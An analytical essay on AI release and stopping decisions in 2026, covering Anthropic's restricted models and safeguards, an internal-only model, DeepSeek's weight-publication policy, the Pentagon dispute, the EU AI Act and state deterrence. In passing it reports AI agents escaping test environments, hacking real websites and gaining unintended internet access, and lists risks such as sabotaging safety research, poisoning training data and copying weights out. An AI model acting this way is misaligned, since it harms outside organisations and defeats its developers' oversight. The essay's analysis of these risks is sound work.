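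On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop". One week later, it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, and judged the model's safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Anthropic later said that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so the safeguards must have existed in some form on 2 June. Anthropic presumably meant that it had not finished them, but its readers had reason to expect a much longer wait for a general release.

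Fable 5 uses classifiers to detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and passes them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Outsiders competing for bounties spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief attempt.

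Anthropic therefore kept its word by releasing a model of this class only after building safeguards of the kind it had described. But it had never published a threshold for sufficient safeguards, so nobody could check whether these met the standard it had in mind in April. In nine weeks, the company went from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version, a speed that Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stressed.

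Anthropic still restricts access, but in another form. Alongside Fable 5, it gave its partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This suits most customers, who have no need to attack software, but anyone who defeats the classifiers on Fable, the public version, gains much of what Anthropic is trying to restrict.

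Developers sometimes limit a release after a government request. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI then released it in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

### A model that stays inside the company

In August, Anthropic disclosed a model that it had no plans to release outside the company. Its risk report called it Model 2 and described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Staff used it heavily for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

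Anthropic did not cite a danger as its reason or set terms for a later release, so this decision was not a stopping condition. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), attributes the decision to concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Anthropic had reported those concerns and the decision, but had not connected them.

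Mowshowitz considers several explanations. Model 2 might be a specialised internal tool, it might be too dangerous to release, or Anthropic might fear that releasing it would speed up other developers. The scores he quotes fit the first explanation best. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 50.3 percent. On a general index of ability, Model 2 was only about a month's normal progress ahead.

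Keeping a model inside the company stops outsiders from misusing it, but the model can still misbehave, and it can reach code, training data and research that customers never touch. Anthropic's risk report lists eight ways such a model could cause serious harm. The model could do deliberately poor work on safety research, hide weaknesses in the company's code, or add material to training data that makes later models misbehave. It could also copy its own weights to a computer outside the company's control, or run inside the company without anyone monitoring it. Model 2, for example, is used to generate data. If Anthropic trains a later model on that data, a fault in Model 2 could reach the public even though Model 2 is never released.

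Anthropic considers such harm unlikely, mainly because its tests suggest that its models are bad at concealing their actions. It still raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It was also less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem in time. During evaluations, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review begun after the events at OpenAI. Safeguards designed for the public can also miss people who work for the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not cover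 its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026.

A check before internal use addresses these dangers more directly than a check before release. Anthropic ran its first such check in February, reviewing Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before allowing widespread use by staff. A day is very short for finding a fault that appears only in rare situations, but the review came before the model had broad access to the company's systems.

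### Employees who doubt that release is safe

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that staff at the two companies were debating whether future frontier models should be for internal use only, and some thought they should. Many no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released. According to the article, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

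The report followed months of similar worries. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had described concern among researchers in August and noted that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had seen models escape from test environments.

Limiting a model to internal use helps a great deal if the worry is that criminals will use it, but it is an odd remedy for a model that ignores its instructions. Withholding such a model from release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, protects customers but leaves the model working among the company's most sensitive systems. The employees who wanted training to stop were proposing a better remedy for that problem.

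Anthropic accepted part of this argument. It said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither company said what finding would make it do so, although Anthropic announced six days later that it had postponed training its next model.

### Which releases can a developer take back?

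A developer that serves a model online can withdraw it within hours. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an American export control order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it removed both models for everyone the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

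Anthropic could also repair the model while it was unavailable. The government had acted on a report that a technique got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a classifier that blocks this technique more than 99 percent of the time, and restored access on 1 July. The new safeguard then applied to everyone who used Fable 5.

None of these measures works once a model's weights are published, because the developer can't recall or fix the copies people have downloaded. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate widely.

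A calculation with invented numbers shows how much stronger the evidence of safety should be for publishing a model's weights than for serving the model online. Suppose that either kind of release brings a benefit of 10, but the model may have a hidden ability that does 10 units of harm a week until it is stopped. If the developer serves the model online and can switch it off after two weeks, the harm comes to 20, so release is worthwhile if the chance of the hidden ability is below 50 percent. If the developer publishes the weights and defenders need 100 weeks to catch up, the harm comes to 1,000, so publication is worthwhile only if the chance is below 1 percent. A condition that applies after release can therefore protect people when the model is served online, but a condition for publishing weights has to be met beforehand.

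The contrast is less sharp in practice. Switching off a model does not erase an attack program it has already written, or a rival's model trained on its answers. A company also has reasons not to switch a model off. Anthropic argued that the flaw behind the June order was too minor to justify a recall, and it withdrew the models because the law required it to. Anthropic may have been right, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would be tempted to say the same about a serious flaw.

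### DeepSeek's condition for publishing weights

DeepSeek adopted a condition that applies before it publishes a model. Its *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, published on 3 December, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. The company assesses each model separately in each area, because a model that is unremarkable overall may still be dangerous in one of them. The business magazine Inc. Russia gives the fullest account of the policy's three levels.

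| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open models | The planned checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open models, but below the leading closed ones | A further risk assessment and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee; publication may be in stages |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A "red line" assessment that finds a documented margin of safety |

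A single area at L3 triggers the strictest condition. If DeepSeek cannot show a margin of safety, it may delay publication, publish another version instead or limit some of the model's abilities. It decides separately whether to offer the model through its website and API, so it could still sell access to a model that fails the test for publication.

Before deciding whether to publish a model's weights, DeepSeek will test the model with its online service's safety filters turned off. As Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains, those filters do not necessarily come with a copy that someone runs elsewhere, so testing only the chatbot would make the weights look safer than they are. Turning off the filters is an important improvement, but attackers can also retrain a model to remove its remaining tendency to refuse, so the most informative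 test would include such retraining.

The levels depend on what other developers have released. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek's new model scores 70, which puts it at L2. If another developer then publishes weights that score 75, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 without becoming less dangerous. DeepSeek could reasonably argue that attackers would use the stronger model anyway, but Stelling and colleagues criticised other companies' frameworks for this kind of comparison with competitors.

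Translations differ on how firmly the rule binds DeepSeek at L3. A Russian newspaper article, АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, reports that publication "cannot take place" without the margin of safety, while a Bulgarian report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, says it "may be stopped". The Bulgarian version, like xAI's shutdown clause, would only permit the company to do what it could already do. Inc. Russia also describes a requirement, so the stricter reading is more likely.

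DeepSeek assesses its own models at every level. Its committee approves models at L2, and the company documents the margin of safety at L3 internally. It says its red lines are based mainly on expert judgement and a developing international discussion. Company officials also decide under Meta's framework, but if they misjudge a model served online, the mistake is easier to correct than it would be after releasing the weights.

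If DeepSeek releases the weights, anyone with enough computing power can test the model, but it will be too late to recall it. If the company withholds them, outsiders will know only what it chooses to explain, which so far has been little. In 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* reported from an unnamed source that the company ran frontier-risk tests, which Chinese firms did not make public. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model that December, it reported no safety testing. The Bulgarian report cites an analysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, which found published safety test results for only 3.6 percent of the models.

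### Prudence, advertising and commercial advantage

Sceptics who see such announcements as advertising can point to GPT-2. The Blaze notes that OpenAI called it too risky to release in 2019, although later models are far better at writing misleading text. The timing of recent warnings also invites suspicion. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that within two weeks both companies warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

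The GPT-2 precedent is weak evidence about Mythos Preview, because outsiders have confirmed what the newer model can do. Software maintainers have repaired flaws it found, and Anthropic's partners have used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. This does not settle why Anthropic restricted the model, since a real ability is also effective advertising.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to limit access. Its launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offered Mythos Preview to participants through their cloud services. The company may have been short of computing power, as it was in June, when it rationed Fable 5 on its subscription plans. Fable 5's classifiers also block attempts at distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic says this is meant to keep dangerous abilities from spreading without safeguards, which is plausible,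 but it also protects the company's lead.

Other decisions are harder to explain as marketing. Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards. It set the classifiers so cautiously that they blocked harmless requests, which annoyed paying customers. It also required businesses to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate attacks. A company that wanted only the reputation for having a dangerous model would not need to make the product worse. Marketing explains Model 2 even less well, since Anthropic disclosed it in a 186-page report and described it as routine.

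Statements by employees also support the view that the fear is genuine. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that "this is not a marketing stunt" and that executives express more fear in private than in the press, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, agreed with him. These statements do not establish that fear, rather than a shortage of computing power, determined how any particular model was released.

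DeepSeek's motives are harder to judge, because it has not yet withheld a model under the policy. Openness made the company popular, and as recently as July its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that even its most powerful models would be open. Withholding weights could send customers to Alibaba or Moonshot, whose models they can still run on their own computers. It could also make the customers who stay more dependent on DeepSeek's paid online service, as Inc. Russia points out. How DeepSeek handles the first model that fails the test at L3 will provide better evidence. If it withholds the weights because the model is too good at hacking, and also limits hacking on its own service, safety is the more likely motive. If it sells the same ability online to anyone who pays, the policy will look more like a way to keep its best models to itself.

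## Governments' conditions for developers: a Pentagon ultimatum and European law

Developers made most of the decisions described so far, but governments can also tell a developer what will happen if it doesn't do as they ask. In February 2026, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on military use of Claude and threatened to shut the company out of government work if it refused. Since August, the European Commission has been able to take a dangerous model off the market under a procedure that developers can read in advance.

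### What the Pentagon demanded

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the largely undisputed background. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Claude on terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms were in force, it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025, it asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract.

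Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough to run weapons without a human involved. Its objection to surveillance was partly about the law. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. "All lawful uses" would therefore include a kind of surveillance that Congress had never considered.

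The department did not want a supplier to have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a limit. A commander could reasonably object to phoning a supplier during an operation. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

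On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 pm on Friday, 27 February. If Anthropic did not agree to all lawful uses by then, the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk and prevent it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department or any other agency. Alternatively, Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

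The Pentagon threatened to remove a model from use because the developer would not loosen its safeguards, whereas most stopping conditions apply to developers whose safeguards are too weak.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He noted that two of the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He also said the department's new contract language had "made virtually no progress" on the two limits (Fortune, 2026).

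### What officials carried out

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for those that depended on it. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the changeover. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and barred every military contractor from doing any business with the company.

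| Penalty threatened on 24 February | What officials did | Position in November |
|---|---|---|
| Designation as a supply-chain risk | Made two designations under different laws, both dated 3 March | A court had struck down one, and the other was in force |
| No work with other federal agencies | Trump ordered it, and agencies began complying within hours | Blocked by a court |
| No work with the department's contractors | Hegseth banned all business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military | Blocked; government lawyers conceded that it had no basis in law |
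| Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | Nothing | Not used |

Anthropic answered the same evening that no punishment would change its position and that it would go to court. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), it also told customers that the law did not allow Hegseth's ban on contractors. It said a designation could cover only contractors' work for the department, so they could go on using Claude in their other work.

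The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the letter left the vast majority of customers unaffected. He offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the changeover, and apologised for the tone of a leaked internal message he had written on the day of the announcements.

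### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued twice because the department had relied on two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under each to a different court. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under the law protecting the military's own supply chain go through the ordinary courts, while those under the law covering all federal procurement go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

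The cases came out differently largely because the two laws define a supply-chain risk in different words. The military law defines it as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The procurement law uses "any person" instead of "an adversary", and "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert".

In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked all the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the military law was aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier who argues openly over contract terms is not a saboteur. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

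The department's own record counted heavily against it. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote the risk assessment, although the regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. His four-page memorandum was dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. In it he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it had no access to models running on military systems, government lawyers argued instead that it might tamper with a future version. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

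Lin did not order the department to buy anything. It remained free to drop Anthropic as a supplier by ordinary means.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential, and on 8 April it declined to suspend the other designation while the case went on. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military technology during a war. On 25 September, they upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but decided that the procurement law concerns a supplier's conduct, whatever its motives.

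In the majority's view, Anthropic had trained Claude not to perform certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the judges counted this as manipulating the product's design. Lin had looked at the limits on surveillance and weapons, which existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see the military's requests nor block them. The two courts could therefore both be right about the facts, and the D.C. majority said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions.

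The majority's reading extends well beyond this dispute, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its aims. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading fits the rest of the definition better, because sabotage and malice are unlike a safeguard that the supplier has told its customer about.

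Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers nearly every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In the meantime, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems, and contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department. Other agencies may use it, and some had begun using Mythos Preview by April.

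### Why a deadline and a penalty did not bring compliance

As written, the ultimatum was one of the clearest government conditions of the year, with an exact deadline, one demand and several named penalties. Snyder and Borghard found that leaders who issue unambiguous ultimatums have usually already decided to fight, and the Pentagon may also have made its decision before issuing this one.

Anthropic had reason to doubt that giving in would have ended the matter. As Schelling's example of the spies shows, a threat works only if the other side believes that compliance will bring relief. Lin read a later government filing as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the penalties, because officials said they would still have feared tampering. Lawyers took that position months afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened on the day.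 Michael's email suggests instead that the department still wanted a deal. But Anthropic had to decide without knowing which attitude would prevail, and Trump acted before the deadline passed.

The department also made its threat less believable by praising Claude. Hegseth told Amodei that it had "exquisite capabilities", and he and Trump both needed a transition of up to six months, so excluding Claude was going to hurt the military too. Officials still carried out the threat, so Anthropic was wrong if it had assumed they were bluffing.

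A third weakness was that the penalties went beyond what the law allowed. Anthropic could tell its customers within hours that most of what Hegseth had announced would not survive a legal challenge, and a month later a judge agreed. The expected penalty was therefore much smaller than the announced one, though still large. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and it estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

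Complying would also have hurt Anthropic. Amodei had called for "bright red lines" on these uses in a January essay, so retreating under pressure would have damaged his credibility with his own staff and other AI researchers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The April order, reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), mentions evidence that the company gained financially from refusing. The government made a similar argument in California, pointing to the rise in Anthropic's valuation. Lin attributed that rise to her own injunction, which had kept the penalties from taking effect.

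The ultimatum failed with Anthropic, but the department reached a deal with OpenAI on the day it expired. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Lin's finding that officials wanted a "public example" implies that they aimed partly to discourage other suppliers from raising concerns. If so, they may have had some success, because trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

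### When the European Commission can act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead penalises developers whose precautions are too weak. It has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and stricter ones for those that pose a "systemic risk". This is roughly a danger that comes from the most advanced abilities, could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights across the EU, and can spread widely through products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

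The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. It has three main powers, and the Act attaches a different legal test to each:

1. It may request information. Under Article 91, it can ask for the documents that the Act obliges a developer to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and mention the fines for a false or misleading answer.
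2. It may evaluate the model. Article 92 allows this if the information was not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including the source code.
3. It may require measures where "necessary and appropriate". Under Article 93, it can tell the developer to meet its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

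The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Act does not repeat this test for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. It requires only that these most drastic measures be necessary and appropriate, which is a vaguer standard. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission could hardly ban a model over a missing document. But Article 93 does not specify how dangerous a model must be before the Commission can take it off the market.

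Before the European Commission imposes a measure under the AI Act, it must normally give its reasons and allow the developer at least ten working days to respond, although it can skip the hearing in an emergency. It may also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers in that dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

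A developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request, refuses access or fails to carry out a required measure can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

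The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or impose fines until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

Unlike the law Amodei proposed in November, Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run. The Commission can keep a model away from European customers, but the developer could still train it and use it elsewhere. A recall would also have little effect on weights a developer has already published.

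### What the Code of Practice asks developers to say

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their obligations. The chapter on safety and security requires signatories to write down in advance how they will decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. They must define measurable levels of risk, usually by what the model can do, and leave a safety margin. They must also describe the safeguards for each level and explain whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead.

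Signatories promise to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. If they do not, or expect that they soon will not, they must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, then add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding.

The code's condition covers development, which Article 93 does not mention, and it states what must happen before work resumes. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable, as under the Seoul commitments, but under the code the AI Office receives the company's framework and can question it. A company that sets its limit unreasonably high would have to defend it to an authority that can test the model and impose a fine.

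### Does the law reach a laboratory test?

The Commission may soon use these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was already asking the two companies how they contain and test their models.

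The Next Web also reported that some lawyers argue the Act does not apply to such tests at all. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development carried out before a model reaches the market. The exemption seems to apply if an agent escaped while its developer was testing an unreleased model. But it is based on the idea that a product still in the laboratory cannot hurt the public, and these agents did affect people outside.

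The same article excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. A developer whose agent reaches the internet by accident was not running that kind of trial, so the exclusion does not settle the question against the companies.

The Commission would have a stronger case if the model was already on sale when the incident happened, since the exemption covers only work done before release. It could also argue that a developer with weak containment has failed to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the models it sells, and cite the escapes as evidence. But if the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the Act has a serious gap, because agents can do damage before any customer has used them.

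### The White House Accord

AI companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation of Anthropic. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) The accord's commitments are voluntary, but the government has since set deadlines for them. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

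Neither deadline depends on what a model can do or requires a company to halt, withdraw or restrict one. The January standards could in principle include a rule about when to stop. The auditors may matter more, because they could report a company that broke its promise to stop. But each company hires its own auditor, and must do so a month before the standards are due.

### Comparing the three

| | Pentagon ultimatum | AI Act | White House Accord |
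|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Exact demand and deadline; contradictory penalties | Clear procedure and maximum fine; vague test for removing a model | Clear dates and tasks; no trigger for stopping |
| Officials' discretion | Very wide in practice, until courts intervened | Wide, but they must give reasons | Wide, since the government can press for more without new legislation |
| Review by courts | After the penalties had begun, with conflicting results | Judges can annul a measure and change a fine | Little to review, because the commitments are voluntary |
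| How a developer complies | Sign the contract, with no assurance that this would be enough | Answer requests, give access, and negotiate commitments | Appoint a team and an auditor |

Anthropic knew from the ultimatum what to sign and by when, but it could not know which penalty it faced, how far that penalty would extend, or whether signing would prevent it. The company received the memorandum with the government's reasons only after it had sued. Under the AI Act, a developer would usually get the reasons first and have a chance to answer them.

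Courts protected Anthropic, but slowly and only in part. The court in California took 27 days to issue its provisional order, and the D.C. Circuit took almost seven months to reach the opposite result under a different law. A developer in Europe could wait even longer, and the Commission's decision would stay in force during a challenge unless the court suspended it.

The accord is the easiest of the three to comply with, mainly because it asks for the least, but it is also the hardest to refuse on principle. After February, any company that declines a voluntary request from this administration has to consider what officials might do next and which of their threats a court would block.

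## Threats between states to stop a rival's AI project

A government can order a company at home to withdraw a model, but it has no such authority in another country. To stop a project there, it can negotiate or threaten harm if the work continues. Some American strategists expect the United States and China to hold back each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

### What makes a threat work

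Deterrence means discouraging someone from doing something by convincing them that the penalty would outweigh the benefit. The target must know what is forbidden, believe that doing it will bring the penalty, and expect to avoid the penalty by refraining.

A threatened penalty is hard to believe when it would also ruin the state imposing it. No one expects a government to start a nuclear war over a minor provocation. Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state does something that might lead to war without anyone choosing it, such as sending warships to within a few metres of a rival's. Suppose each side would lose 100 in a war and the dispute is worth 5 to the state making the threat. That state would never choose war, but it might accept a 2 percent risk of one, which is an expected loss of 2. The rival faces the same risk and gives way if the dispute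 is worth less than 2 to it.

### A clear line and a vague one

Another example with invented numbers shows what happens when a rival state does not know exactly where the line is. The rival can advance its AI project to any point x between 0 and 1. It gains x, and loses 0.8 if another state punishes it for crossing the line.

If the rival knows that the line is at 0.6 and that punishment is certain, it stops just below 0.6, because going all the way would leave it with only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

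Now suppose it thinks that the line could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, with every point equally likely. If it advances to a point x in that range, the chance that it has crossed the line is (x − 0.4)/0.4, so on average it ends up with

x − 0.8 × (x − 0.4)/0.4 = 0.8 − x.

This falls as x rises, so the rival stops at 0.4. The vague line holds it back further than the clear one did.

But vagueness can make punishment less likely, because the state that made the threat can claim that the rival never crossed the line, and its allies may disagree about whether it did. If the chance of punishment falls to one half, the average loss from crossing is only 0.4. The rival can then go all the way to 1 and expect 0.6, which is better than the 0.4 it gets by stopping. Because the rival gives up more by stopping at the vague line, deterring it requires at least a three in four chance of punishment,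 compared with one in two for a clear line at 0.6.

The model leaves out a great deal. In it, the punishing state loses nothing by punishing, never punishes by mistake, and faces no retaliation. The rival does not fear what the other state would do with its own AI if the rival stopped. The rival's gains also rise smoothly, whereas the last step to a decisive lead might bring a country far more than all the earlier steps. If reaching 1 were worth 3 instead of 1, the rival would do so even if punishment were certain.

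### Doubt about what a rival has

States can also be vague about their own abilities. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power deciding whether to attack a small one that may have built advanced weapons. A hawkish big power always attacks and a dovish one never does. An opportunistic one wants to attack only if the small power is unarmed. Suppose it gains 1 from any attack but also loses 10 if the small power is armed (these numbers are invented too). It then holds back if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that the small power is armed. The small power can therefore protect itself by refusing inspections, even if it has built no weapons.

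The small power would have more reason to arm if inspectors could expose it as unarmed. Ambiguity about whether it has weapons can therefore limit their spread. For some costs of arming, the ambiguity benefits both sides, although the big power will sometimes attack a country that turns out to be armed. If weapons are so expensive that the small power would not build them even under inspection, the big power gains nothing from the ambiguity.

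In this model, a country that reveals its weapons may look like one that would share them with terrorists, and so invite an attack. Staying silent therefore need not make a country look guilty, the way it did for labs in the earlier example about test results.

In the model, weapons usually protect the small power. But a state close to a decisive lead in AI could provoke an attack before that lead was any use in defence, so it would have good reason to hide its progress. Inspections would still be a risk to it, because inspectors who learn how far a project has got may also learn how to disable it.

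Nuclear powers differ in how clearly they say when they would use nuclear weapons. China has pledged never to use them first, while the United States prefers "calculated ambiguity", deliberately vague language about when it might use them. Mazzone (2024), in *The Illogic of US Nuclear Declaratory Policy in Today's Strategic Environment*, argues that this ambiguity made sense during the Cold War, when the United States had one strategic adversary, but does not suit a world in which it faces both Russia and China. The two governments may interpret the same vague statement differently.

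### The red line in Syria

On 20 August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Barack Obama said that he would regard it as a red line if "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" began moving around or being used. He said this "would change my calculus", but did not specify how many weapons would cross the line or how the United States would respond.

By June 2013, American officials had concluded that Syrian forces had used small amounts of chemical weapons several times, and the government responded by promising the rebels more support. On 21 August, a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people by the American count. Obama decided to launch air strikes, but Britain's parliament voted against taking part, and on 31 August he announced that he would ask Congress first. Congress looked likely to refuse. In September, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and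 Syria agreed. By the middle of 2014, it had shipped out about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals under international supervision, and the United States had not attacked.

The US red line on Syria's use of chemical weapons failed as a deterrent, and critics often cite it as the classic empty threat. Syria used the weapons, first in small amounts that tested the line and then on a large scale. But the threat of air strikes helped bring about the disarmament that followed. By then the demand was specific, inspectors could check whether Syria was meeting it, and Syria could expect to avoid the strikes if it did. The success was incomplete, because Syrian forces used sarin again in April 2017. President Trump responded within days by firing 59 cruise missiles at an air base.

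### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

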